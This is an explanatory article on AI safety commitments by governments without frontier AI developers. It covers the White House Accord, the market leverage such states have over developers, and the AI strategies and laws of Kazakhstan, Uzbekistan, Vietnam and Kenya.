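# AI safety commitments by states without frontier AI developers

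## States without frontier developers, and what commitment and influence mean

AI safety commitments by states without frontier AI developers are public undertakings to reduce harm from AI, made by governments whose countries have no companies building the most capable systems. Most governments are in this position, including those of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya, which differ a good deal in population, income and foreign ties. A few companies in the United States and China train the leading models and people almost everywhere use them, so a ministry in Nairobi or Tashkent has to deal with the effects of choices made in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Whether such a state can keep a promise about AI is easy to confuse with whether keeping it changes how companies abroad develop the technology, but a state can succeed at one and fail at the other.

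### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about a rash without having been designed specifically for those tasks. Which models count as frontier changes as newer ones overtake them. Legislators want a fixed definition, so they usually set a threshold for the number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than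 10^25 operations carries systemic risk.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months, and very few organisations can buy or rent that many. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, since a developer with better methods can train a stronger model with less of it, but it gives a rough idea of which developers are competing at the frontier. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues place both below California's 10^26 threshold, based on outside estimates of their computation.

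The model layer is the trained model itself, a very large file of numbers that the developer produces at the end of training. The application layer is everything built on top of it, including chatbots, hospital tools and customer-service systems, and the organisations that run them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children to show why the distinction matters. Whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and its developer's safety tuning, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. A government that regulates only local products can punish the people who make them, but it has no say over the developer's training data or safety tuning.

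These governments must deal with companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. A licence has force because an authority can stop whoever works without one, and a Kenyan regulator cannot stop a training run in Texas. Its officials can ask the company for test results, but they have no right to enter its offices, question its staff or copy its files. Tax is a partial exception, because a state can charge sales tax on the subscriptions its residents buy, but the company's profits, payroll and property are elsewhere. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, worries about taxation for a reason unrelated to safety. If AI wipes out jobs, the United States can tax the developers to pay for welfare, and other countries will find that much harder.

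Fines have a similar weakness. A state can fine a foreign company, but it can collect the money only if the company has assets in the country, such as an office or a bank account, or wants to keep selling there. In many states the company has no such assets, so collection depends on its wish to keep selling.

The developers' own documents show how little control foreign governments have over these companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose the majority of the directors, and a single special share will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A foreign government that bought ordinary shares could therefore lose every vote.

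### The White House Accord

The US government has the most say over these companies, and for now it mostly asks them to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. Companies should run internal controls that monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

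The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) interprets it as formalized industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording is softest for the board committees, which companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have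 no deadline for finishing. A company could hire its auditor on time, receive the audit years later and still have kept its commitment.

The US government also has other ways to influence developers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. The administration had still not published it in September, when advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

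No foreign government or Chinese developer signed the Accord. Britain comes closest to having inside knowledge because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, while officials in Kazakhstan or Vietnam learn about the Accord's deadlines from the news.

### Middle powers and smaller states

Writers on AI policy call many of the countries outside the United States and China "middle powers", but they disagree on which ones qualify. The term usually means the advanced economies other than those two. Leicht offers the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, applies the term much more broadly, to every country that is not a great power, including small ones.

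Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a state that currently hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models as they are being created, but has some leverage over how companies deploy them and what developers have to demonstrate. That leverage comes from its market, regional influence or rule-making.

France is a middle power either way, although under the positional definition its place hangs on Mistral staying below 10^26 operations. One larger training run and France leaves the category. The United Arab Emirates is outside the G20, so the proxy drops it, which is awkward because Leicht treats it as the one middle power that has bargained seriously over AI. It had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and by his account it got Washington to change its export rules. Schwab and colleagues include it. (The bargain was about where chips may go. Nothing in it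 required a developer to train or test a model differently.)

Kenya fails the usual test on income alone. Schwab and colleagues include it because it is drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and this seems the better approach if the question is who might affect AI governance. Kazakhstan is harder to classify. It hosts no frontier developer, has some influence in Central Asia and has written an AI law, so it could qualify by position. Its absence from the sample of twenty, like that of Uzbekistan and Vietnam, means little, because the team chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread, with no Central Asian grouping, and partly for the languages its members could read.

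A smaller state hosts no frontier developer and has too little market, regional influence, resources or rule-making weight to make a developer adjust to it when it acts alone. This category probably has no clear boundary. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on a composite of economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy and institutions. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and the largest gap between adjacent scores is 0.55. They chose the sample to span a range, so some smoothness is to be expected, but no gap looks like a natural break.

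The label also depends on what a state is asking for. Vietnam is trying to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one percent to eight within ten years. Liu uses this example to argue that leverage comes from a country's place in the supply chain as well as from its size. If Vietnam succeeds, it might have influence in a negotiation about chips but very little in one about how a developer tests its models.

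### What makes a promise a commitment

A safety commitment is a state's public undertaking to do, require or refuse something in order to reduce harm from AI, stated precisely enough that an outsider could notice a breach. "We will promote trustworthy AI" does not qualify, because nothing would count as breaking it. A health ministry would be making a commitment if it announced that, from January 2028, no public hospital would use an AI system until an independent laboratory had tested it in the local language and the ministry had published the result. A journalist could show that a hospital had used a system with no published result.

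A commitment is realistic if the state has the power to carry it out, can pay for it, can show that it was done, and can keep to it under foreign pressure.

The ministry has the power to keep the hospital promise because it runs the hospitals. It is less certain to have the money, since people who can test a medical AI system in Uzbek or Swahili are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Publication shows that the promise was kept, provided the ministry says what the laboratory measured. Schwab and colleagues apply a similar standard to laws, and do not count a duty to audit at fixed intervals as an evaluation rule if it doesn't specify what the audit examines. Under the Accord, anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder for an outsider to establish whether the company's controls work.

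Governments tend not to plan for whether their commitments would hold under foreign pressure. The Biden administration's chip export rules, since withdrawn, sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. Leicht thinks later controls could extend to the models themselves, and that the United States could attach conditions to continued access. A government that depends on one supplier for chips, cloud services and models will hesitate to enforce a rule the supplier dislikes. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on the two leaders as unavoidable and suggests four responses: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. A state that hedges can refuse one supplier more easily, while a state that aligns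 may get better terms but have less freedom to refuse.

Some promises pass every test because they are empty. Uzbekistan could pledge never to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It has the power to keep that pledge, it would give up nothing, its compliance would be visible, and no foreign government would object. But the pledge would change nothing, because nobody in the country was about to train such a model.

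Commitments differ in what they govern:

- The state's own use covers the AI that ministries, schools, police and armed forces buy and the way they use it. Power is greatest here, although military use is often secret. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their mapping because outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.
- The state's market covers the conditions on anyone who offers AI to people in the country. On paper the power is complete. In practice it depends on whether the foreign company would rather comply, leave, or carry on and wait to see if anyone blocks it.
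- The state's territory covers what physically stands there, such as data centres, chips and power supply. A government can close a building. The chips inside usually came with an American export licence, so foreign pressure matters a great deal.
- The state's voice abroad covers declarations, treaties, votes and joint action with other governments. A signature is cheap and easy to show. What followed from it is usually much harder to show.

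### Influence over development and over deployment

A state has influence over deployment when it changes how companies offer an AI system, or how people use it, in its own territory. For example, Kenya would have this influence if it required chatbots to tell users that they are machines and companies added a notice for Kenyan users. The underlying model would not change.

Influence over development is a change in what a developer trains, tests, withholds or releases that would not have happened without the state's action. Withholding a model counts if the developer decides not to release it at all because of what the state did, but not if the developer only keeps it out of that country, which is a change in deployment.

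The last part of the definition, "would not have happened without", is the counterfactual test, and it rules out many apparent successes. If Kazakhstan passed a law in 2027 requiring every frontier developer to hire an outside safety auditor, OpenAI, Google and the other signatories would comply at once, because they had already agreed to do so at the White House. The Kazakh government could report full compliance, but its law would have had no effect on them. The law might have affected a Chinese developer that cared enough about the Kazakh market to hire an auditor it would not otherwise have hired.

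Nobody can observe what a developer would have done if the state had not acted, so evidence of the state's influence is always indirect. The evidence is stronger if the developer changed course soon after the state acted, if no government of a larger market had asked for the same thing, and if the developer cites the state's rule as the reason in its own documents. A rule that merely copies the European Union's will usually fail the second test. Such a rule has almost no influence on development today, though it might begin to matter if the European rule were repealed.

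Most national rules are not aimed at AI development. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the European Union that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Some writers, including Leicht, doubt that states without frontier developers should try to influence development. A rough estimate of how much pressure such a state could exert would help in judging whether they are right.

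### What a market is worth to a developer

In an invented example, a developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, and a state that accounts for 0.1% of it brings in $50 million a year.

The state first demands documentation: a description of the model, test results and a local contact. This costs the developer $5 million, which it pays because it would otherwise lose $50 million of revenue. The state then demands a change to the model itself, which would mean retraining, testing again and perhaps maintaining a second version. This would cost $200 million, more than the revenue it would protect, so the developer leaves.

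In general, the developer stays if *s* × *R* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the state's share of revenue, *R* is total revenue and *C* is the cost of complying, so the break-even share is *C*/*R*. This is 0.01% for the documentation, a share that a fairly poor country might reach, and 0.4% for the change to the model.

No developer publishes revenue by country in enough detail to check whether 0.1% is a sensible figure for these states. OpenAI's published rankings use messages per person and exclude its business products (OpenAI, 2026). The best public data on countries' shares of use come from Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, which counted conversations on the free and Pro versions of its Claude chatbot. The table shows these shares and the revenue each would represent if the developer in the illustration earned its revenue in the same proportions.

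| Country | Share of Claude.ai use, 2025 | Same share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | $10.8 billion |
| India | 7.2% | $3.6 billion |
| France | 2.2% | $1.1 billion |
| Vietnam | 1.1% | $550 million |
| South Africa (30th) | 0.5% | $250 million |
| Kenya, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | roughly 0.02% to 0.5% each | $10 million to $250 million each |

The last row gives a range. All three countries fall outside the top thirty, so each has a share of at most about 0.5%. They also appear in an Anthropic chart limited to countries with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million, which puts each share above about 0.02%. So 0.1% is plausible for any of the three, and Vietnam is not comparable to them. Anthropic (2026) found no sign by November 2025 that countries with low use were catching up.

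Conversations are a poor proxy for revenue, though, and they probably overstate Vietnam's share. The count includes free users, who pay nothing, and leaves out business contracts, which bring in much of the revenue. In Anthropic's data, use per head rises by about 0.7% for every 1% increase in GDP per head, and willingness to pay for a subscription surely rises with income too. Vietnam's 1.1% of conversations may therefore correspond to well under 1.1% of revenue, and it is unclear whether its revenue share exceeds 0.4%.

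If eight states worth 0.1% each make the same demand together, they are worth $400 million to the developer. The developer makes the $200 million change once for all of them and is still $200 million better off than if it had left, so it complies. The demand would also work with five states, which are worth $250 million, but with four their value would only equal the cost. The states must all want the same change. If they made eight different demands, each costing $200 million, meeting any one of them would cost the developer more than leaving that state, which is worth only $50 million.

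The numbers are easy to upset:

- Revenue overstates what the developer would lose, because serving customers costs money. If half the revenue goes on that, the eight states are worth $200 million and the group merely breaks even.
- The sums above cover a single year. If the $200 million is a one-off cost and the developer looks five years ahead, even the lone state brings in $250 million over the period, and the developer might stay.
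- The developer may fear that giving in to one group will invite demands from others, and refuse a change that would pay for itself.

A state's threat to shut a product out works only if the developer believes the state would do it, and doing it would hurt the state's own citizens. *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (Kanali, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 42.1% of Kenya's internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest figure in the world. Search Engine Journal reports that Uzbek and Kazakh were among the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT in June 2026. Many of these people study or work with ChatGPT and pay little or nothing for it. This puts a state like Kenya in a very weak bargaining position, since withdrawal would hurt a great many Kenyans and barely affect OpenAI's finances. India has about 100 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users,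 according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*, so a withdrawal there would hurt both India and OpenAI.

A threat by Kenya to give up ChatGPT would be easier to believe if Kenyans could switch to a rival chatbot or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), because losing ChatGPT would then hurt them less. But the substitute might not meet the safety demand either, so carrying out the threat could leave Kenyans with a product no safer than the one they lost.

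Each of the eight states makes this calculation for itself, and their answers will differ. A developer could avoid the $200 million change by offering separate terms to just the four members whose citizens depend on the product most.

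## What the national AI strategies of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya promise

The national AI strategies of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya are mainly plans for getting AI into use. They contain hardly any safety demands, which a state needs if it is to bargain with a developer over safety. A national AI strategy lists what a government wants from the technology, names the ministries in charge and sometimes gives dates and figures. It binds officials and affects companies later, through tenders, subsidies and laws. All four strategies have passages on safety, but most of these do not meet the definition of a commitment because no one could show that the government had broken them.

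### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has two overlapping documents. The newer and higher-ranking is the Digital Qazaqstan strategy, which runs to 2029. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev approved it on 9 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*. According to *Kazakhstan adopts national strategy for large-scale digitalization, AI rollout* (2026), a news item from Italy's trade agency ICE, the decree gave the government three months to write an implementation plan and made the heads of state agencies personally responsible for the main targets.

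Under an official plan published by Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee, the digital ministry was to become the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025, headed by a deputy prime minister. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs a Digital Headquarters above the ministry, and an interdepartmental commission handles operations, according to the Prime Minister's *Implementation of Presidential Instructions*. President Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence in a January decree, according to Ammon News' *Digital Kazakhstan*. The plan for the year has 100 initiatives, according to the technology park Astana Hub.

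The targets mostly concern how many people and organisations use AI. By 2029, at least 80% of graduates of schools, colleges and universities should have basic AI skills, and public services should take half as long to deliver, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*. The ministry's summary, the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, also lists targets of three domestic "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) and at least a doubling of IT exports. The action plan's target is for exports to grow by at least 50%. The government may have lowered the target between the two documents, or they may count from different years.

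The same summary predicts that AI and digitalization will add 1.5 percentage points a year to GDP. That is a lot for an economy with a five percent growth target, and it is unclear how anyone could check it. A month earlier, Tokayev had complained that general indicators often create "an illusion of efficiency" and told the government to work out how to measure the digital economy's effect on GDP, according to the president's office (Akorda, *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the second meeting of the AI Development Council*, 2026).

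The ministry forecasts market investment of $10.5 billion to $16.5 billion over three years but gives no figure for public spending. That fits the decree, which relies on private initiative to ease pressure on the budget.

Safety in Digital Qazaqstan mostly means cybersecurity: better encryption, protection of critical facilities and a system against online fraud. It also includes policing, where the ministry plans to use AI and "behavioral video analytics" to cut incident response times by a third. A safety rule might well restrict that use of AI. The plan comes closest to a commitment when it promises to connect government systems to a service through which citizens can see and control how the state uses their personal data. Citizens could check by logging in whether the service works. The promise concerns data more than AI, but AI systems will process much of that data.

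The older document has more to offer on safety. In July 2024 the government approved a Concept for the development of AI from 2024 to 2029, available in a provisional Japanese translation as the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプトの承認について* (2024). It divides AI safety into four kinds:

- Technical safety means algorithms that can cope with errors, failures and false data.
- Ethical safety means fairness and the removal of bias.
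- Legal safety means compliance with existing law, including data protection and human rights.
- Social safety covers jobs and privacy, and includes retraining for workers whose jobs AI automates. (Elsewhere the Concept counts a 90% cut in call-centre staff among the benefits to expect.)

The Concept also includes a principle that humans must rank above AI in the hierarchy of delegated authority and be able to correct what it does. The principle is sensible, but it names no system, office or test, so nobody could show that an official had broken it.

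The government focused on growth. Its approach to regulation is, in translation, "technology first, then regulation", because it believes light rules have given other countries a technological lead. The main risks listed in the Concept are to the programme itself: too little money, too few specialists, emigration of talent, obsolete equipment, poor coordination between ministries and gaps in the law. Even the action plan's chapter on regulation has a commercial target, which is to raise the share of AI start-ups that reach a high market value from 1% in 2024 to 25% in 2029.

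Measure 33 in that chapter, though, is a real commitment that anyone could check. The government promised to adopt an AI law by December 2025, and it did so with the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 17 November 2025. The Concept had sketched what the law should cover, including criteria for safe use, labels on AI-made output and a ban on criminal uses. Kazakhstan has also approved seven national AI standards under the Concept, including on risk management, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence*.

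Measure 37 of Kazakhstan's mid-2024 strategy requires an annual action plan on the risks of creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Responsibility falls to the digital ministry, the Ministry of Defence, the Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms, and the National Security Committee, which is the main intelligence service.

Measure 37 has a deliverable, a deadline and named bodies, which is more than most safety passages have. However, it does not specify what the plan must contain or require its publication. The ministry reports to the government on the Concept by 1 February each year, so an official could notice a missing plan, but an outsider could not distinguish a missing plan from an unpublished one. Publishing even a one-page summary each year would turn the measure into a commitment. It is unclear whether the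 measure still applies under the Digital Qazaqstan strategy, since neither the ministry's summary of the strategy nor the official account of its action plan mentions it.

### Uzbekistan

President Shavkat Mirziyoyev approved Uzbekistan's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* by resolution RP-358 on 14 October 2024. The Ministry of Digital Technologies runs the strategy. Its minister, Sherzod Shermatov, is personally accountable for the results, and Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov oversees the work.

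Uzbekistan's strategy sets targets with intermediate values for 2026 and 2028. Sales of AI-based software and services should grow from $10 million to $1.5 billion by 2030, and AI should power 10% of the services on the government's online portal. The country should also climb from 87th into the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. It rose 17 places in 2024, according to the OECD's *The Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (2025). If it started from 87th, that would put it in 70th place, already ahead of the 2026 target of 75th.

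Uzbekistan's original plan called for 57 AI projects and six research laboratories by 2026. A later decree raised these targets to at least 100 projects and fifteen laboratories by the end of 2026, and called for more than $1 billion of foreign investment in AI infrastructure by 2030, according to UzDaily's *President of Uzbekistan Approves Measures for AI Development*. The President of Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (2026) reports that about 100 projects were under way by May 2026, so the government had nearly met its project target if projects under way count.

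The state's own funding is modest. The ministry gets an interest-free five-year loan of $50 million, a little over a dollar per inhabitant. The government has also spent $24 million on a cluster of AI chips and planned another $45 million of equipment by the end of 2026. The billion dollars is expected foreign investment, so falling short of it would not really be a broken promise.

The strategy contains little on safety, but some of its safety commitments have deadlines. The ministry had to draft ethical rules for AI by December 2025 and send them to the Cabinet in January 2026. Its rules on the security of personal data in AI were due at the Cabinet in December 2025. An outsider with good contacts could check whether the drafts arrived. The strategy left their content almost entirely open, so the ministry could have met both deadlines with documents that protected nobody.

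One sentence in Uzbekistan's resolution requires a new Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy to conduct an expert review of all information systems and software that rely on AI. Taken literally, this covers every phone app with a chatbot, more than any centre in Tashkent could review. Officials probably had state projects in mind. The requirement names the body responsible, and it would be a commitment if the resolution also specified what the experts look for, what happens to a system that fails, and where the results appear.

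The Center also has awkward incentives. It is part of the ministry that has to deliver the AI projects. It can charge for its services, and it can take shares in start-ups in exchange for technical infrastructure and sell them later. It is eventually supposed to cover its own costs. It may therefore evaluate products it partly owns, on behalf of a ministry that needs the number of projects to rise.

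The strategy's list of desirable uses includes some that would worry most people who write AI safety rules, such as biometric monitoring of pupils' attendance and cameras that identify shoppers and analyse their behaviour. Banks in which the state holds a share must carry out AI projects to assess their clients' creditworthiness, but the resolution does not require them to check that the AI treats borrowers fairly.

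At the May 2026 briefing, officials also discussed auditing the cybersecurity of state information systems every two years and restricting those that had not passed. This would be a good commitment if it became a rule, because it sets a schedule and a consequence for not passing. But the audit covers ordinary security flaws, so an AI system could pass it and still give dangerous medical advice.

### Vietnam

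In Vietnam, the Communist Party sets the direction and the government follows with strategies and laws. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, issued Resolution 52 on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in September 2019. In Decision 127 of 26 January 2021, the prime minister approved a National Strategy on Research, Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence until 2030, which the Ministry of Science and Technology leads. The targets for 2030 are for Vietnam to rank among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the top 50 in the world for AI, and to have ten well-known AI brands, three national centres for big data and high-performance computing, and 50 linked open datasets.

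Vietnam's funding targets come from a later and more powerful document, Resolution 57 of 22 December 2024. In it, the Politburo called for at least 3% of the annual state budget to go to science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and for research spending to reach 2% of GDP by 2030. It also raised the goal for AI research to a place in the top three in Southeast Asia. General Secretary To Lam, the party leader, chairs the committee that steers the work. The 3% covers far more than AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the Uzbek loan, but it is an annual share of the budget, which the Kazakh and Uzbek plans don't include.

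Vietnam's 2021 strategy says AI development should put people and businesses at the centre and avoid abuse of the technology and violations of people's rights. Like the Kazakh principle on human control, this guiding principle contains nothing an outsider could check. The strategy predates ChatGPT by almost two years and does not address loss of control, help with weapons or AI-run cyberattacks. Science minister Nguyen Manh Hung announced in 2025 that an updated strategy and an AI law would follow. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, and companies' duties come from that law rather than the strategy.

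### Kenya

Kenya launched its Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025, under the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) describes its main aim as turning the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown products. The strategy's three pillars are infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance and ethics are among the "enablers" that support them. The priority sectors include farming, health care, education and financial services, according to the OECD's entry *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), which Kenya's own contact point supplied.

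Press reports put the cost of Kenya's strategy at Sh152 billion, roughly $1.2 billion. That is more than twenty times the Uzbek loan, and the funding is much less certain. Thiga finds that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, including Google and a British-Kenyan fund. A strategy that relies on donors is limited to what they want to fund. Safety could benefit if a donor cares about it, but the Kenyan government could not promise that.

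Kenya's strategy has the broadest safety language of the four. The government calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms", impact assessments, standards for each sector and public participation. The summary it gave the OECD does not name an authority responsible for these measures, set a date for them or list the systems they would cover. Thiga reports that the timetable for a multi-stakeholder arrangement to oversee the strategy, including a proposed AI Task Force, is still undecided. On 31 December 2025 the government announced an implementation roadmap with five priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap was released* (2025) lists the roadmap as under deliberation. A separate policy on AI and emerging technologies is in preparation.

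Kenya's advantage is that each theme of its strategy has performance indicators and the government plans an evaluation, whereas the Uzbek entry in the same OECD database records only that there has been none. But Kenya's promises are still not precise enough to be checked this way. If one of the indicators counted, for example, how many public bodies had published an impact assessment before using an AI system, a newspaper could compare the count with the target every year.

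### The four compared

| | Main aim | Money | Safety content | Who is bound | Risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan (2024 Concept, 2026 strategy) | AI throughout the economy and the state by 2029 | $10.5–16.5 billion of market investment forecast; no public total | Cybersecurity, control over personal data, broad principles, a deadline for an AI law (met) | Ministries, agency heads, state companies | A yearly plan on artificial general intelligence and a principle on attacks by outside AI systems; nothing on weapons |
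| Uzbekistan (2024) | Top 50 in the readiness index and $1.5 billion of AI software by 2030 | $50 million loan; over $1 billion of foreign investment hoped for | Draft rules on ethics and data, expert review without criteria | Ministries, state-linked banks, in theory all makers of AI software | None |
| Vietnam (2021 strategy, 2024 Politburo resolution) | Top four in Southeast Asia and top 50 worldwide by 2030 | At least 3% of the state budget for all science and digital work | A principle against abuse | Ministries, provinces, party bodies | None |
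| Kenya (2025) | Regional leader and net exporter of AI by 2030 | Sh152 billion reported; heavy reliance on foreign funders | Risk and safety mechanisms, impact assessments, sector standards, all without detail | Mainly the ministry and other public bodies | None named in the official summary |

Kazakhstan's 2024 Concept includes a principle of protecting the country's AI systems and infrastructure from attacks by external AI systems. The action plan contains no measure to implement it, so the principle shows little more than awareness of the risk.

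### Why adoption, skills and language dominate

Tokayev gave the economic reason in May 2026, when he agreed with experts who see Kazakhstan in a "middle-income trap", in which resources and cheap labour stop producing growth before anything replaces them. He also warned that AI concentrates capital and technology in a few countries, and that the resulting gap will become permanent unless governments act. A leader who believes this will see slow adoption as the main danger from AI.

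International rankings also encourage governments to publish strategies. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both have official targets for their place in the Oxford Insights index, and the consultancy's chief executive spoke at Tokayev's council. One component of the index is "vision", which means having a strategy. The Kazakh Concept lists lack of vision among the country's weaknesses, so publishing the Concept was a way to gain points. Another component is "governance and ethics". This may partly explain why the strategies contain ethical principles but so little to enforce them, though a wish to follow international fashion would produce the same result.

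The skills targets respond to a clear shortage of trained people. Kazakhstan plans to train up to 25,000 AI specialists in five years. Uzbek officials report that more than a million people have finished the basic level of the "5 Million AI Leaders" programme, but only 1,500 have finished the professional level. They said at the same briefing that 69% of Uzbek schools have no Wi-Fi and 2,000 have no computer laboratory. A government in that position has many more basic things to buy before a laboratory for testing frontier models.

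Foreign developers have little commercial reason to collect Kazakh text or Uzbek speech. The Kazakh government therefore made a national language model, KazLLM, a central project, and Uzbekistan plans to collect spoken Uzbek. Thiga notes that the Nairobi laboratories of Microsoft, Google and IBM are working on AI tools that include small models for local languages. The Kenyan strategy's priority uses include multilingual chatbots for health and public services.

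These national models are far from the frontier. The second stage of KazLLM called for the computing power of twelve Nvidia DGX H100 machines. Each performs at most about 32 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or about 3.8 × 10^17 for all twelve. They would have to run at full speed for more than eight years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A state that builds a model like this gains translation and speech tools but takes on almost none of a frontier developer's responsibility.

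### The case for putting adoption first

There is a good argument that these governments have their priorities right. If Uzbekistan spent its whole $50 million loan on the risks of frontier models, it would be paying for a benefit shared by the whole world, in an area where it has hardly any influence. If it spends the money on hospitals and farms, the benefit stays in Uzbekistan and arrives soon. Officials report that an AI system at one copper plant cut energy use by 10% and production costs by 15%. These are the government's own figures, and it had every reason to pick its best example, but even half those savings would be worth having.

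Adoption also provides resources that safety work needs. The Uzbek resolution requires the health ministry to assemble datasets for building diagnostic tools, including 10,000 liver-cancer images and 20,000 scans of hearts, lungs and other organs. To test whether a foreign diagnostic tool works on Uzbek patients, a ministry would need the same kind of images, people who understand them and computers to run the test. A poor state that began with a safety institute would still have to create all of this, and would have fewer engineers to hire.

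Wider use could also give a state more bargaining power with developers, because more paying users make its market worth more to them. But in countries where most people use the free version, dependence on the product will probably grow faster than the revenue developers earn there.

These are reasons to spend on adoption first, but they don't justify leaving out safety measures that cost almost nothing. Kazakhstan's yearly plan on artificial general intelligence takes a few officials a few weeks, and a health ministry could decide at little cost who has the power to switch off a faulty system.

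Adoption also makes the risks that the strategies omit more serious. Kazakhstan has already put data from 93 state information systems into a single store, and Uzbekistan plans to bring more than 130 databases into one environment. Combining data makes it more useful for AI, but it also means that one successful break-in could expose far more people. Attackers can use AI as well, so the threat to a ministry with only a few security staff grows as models improve.

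The weakest part of the adoption-first approach is how it rewards officials. Agency heads in Kazakhstan are personally responsible for the strategy's main targets, most of which measure AI use. In Uzbekistan, the government includes AI adoption in its ratings of public bodies' digital progress, and from March 2026 it uses the resulting rankings in a twice-yearly competition between ministries. An Uzbek hospital manager who withdraws an unreliable diagnostic tool lowers the ministry's count of AI projects.

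## Deployment rules: what the four states' AI laws require

Deployment rules are legal conditions on offering or using AI systems in a country. Such a rule can force a hospital to withdraw an unreliable AI tool, regardless of what the ministry's rankings reward. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Uzbekistan brought deployment rules into force in the first half of 2026. A Kenyan bill would go further than any of them in several respects, but a Senate committee wants to drop it.

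### How a risk-based AI law works

The Kazakh and Vietnamese laws and the Kenyan bill follow the European Union's AI Act in sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do and placing heavier duties on the riskier ones.

Depending on the law, either the company behind a system or a regulator first classifies it by risk. A spam filter would normally be low-risk, and its maker would have almost no obligations. The company behind a high-risk system usually has to assess the dangers in advance, keep technical records and make sure a person can overrule the system. Some laws also require a formal check before anyone uses it. A few uses are banned outright, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. Labelling rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark AI-made images. A ministry or commissioner handles complaints, inspects companies and can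 order them to switch a system off. Those who break the rules can face fines or prison terms.

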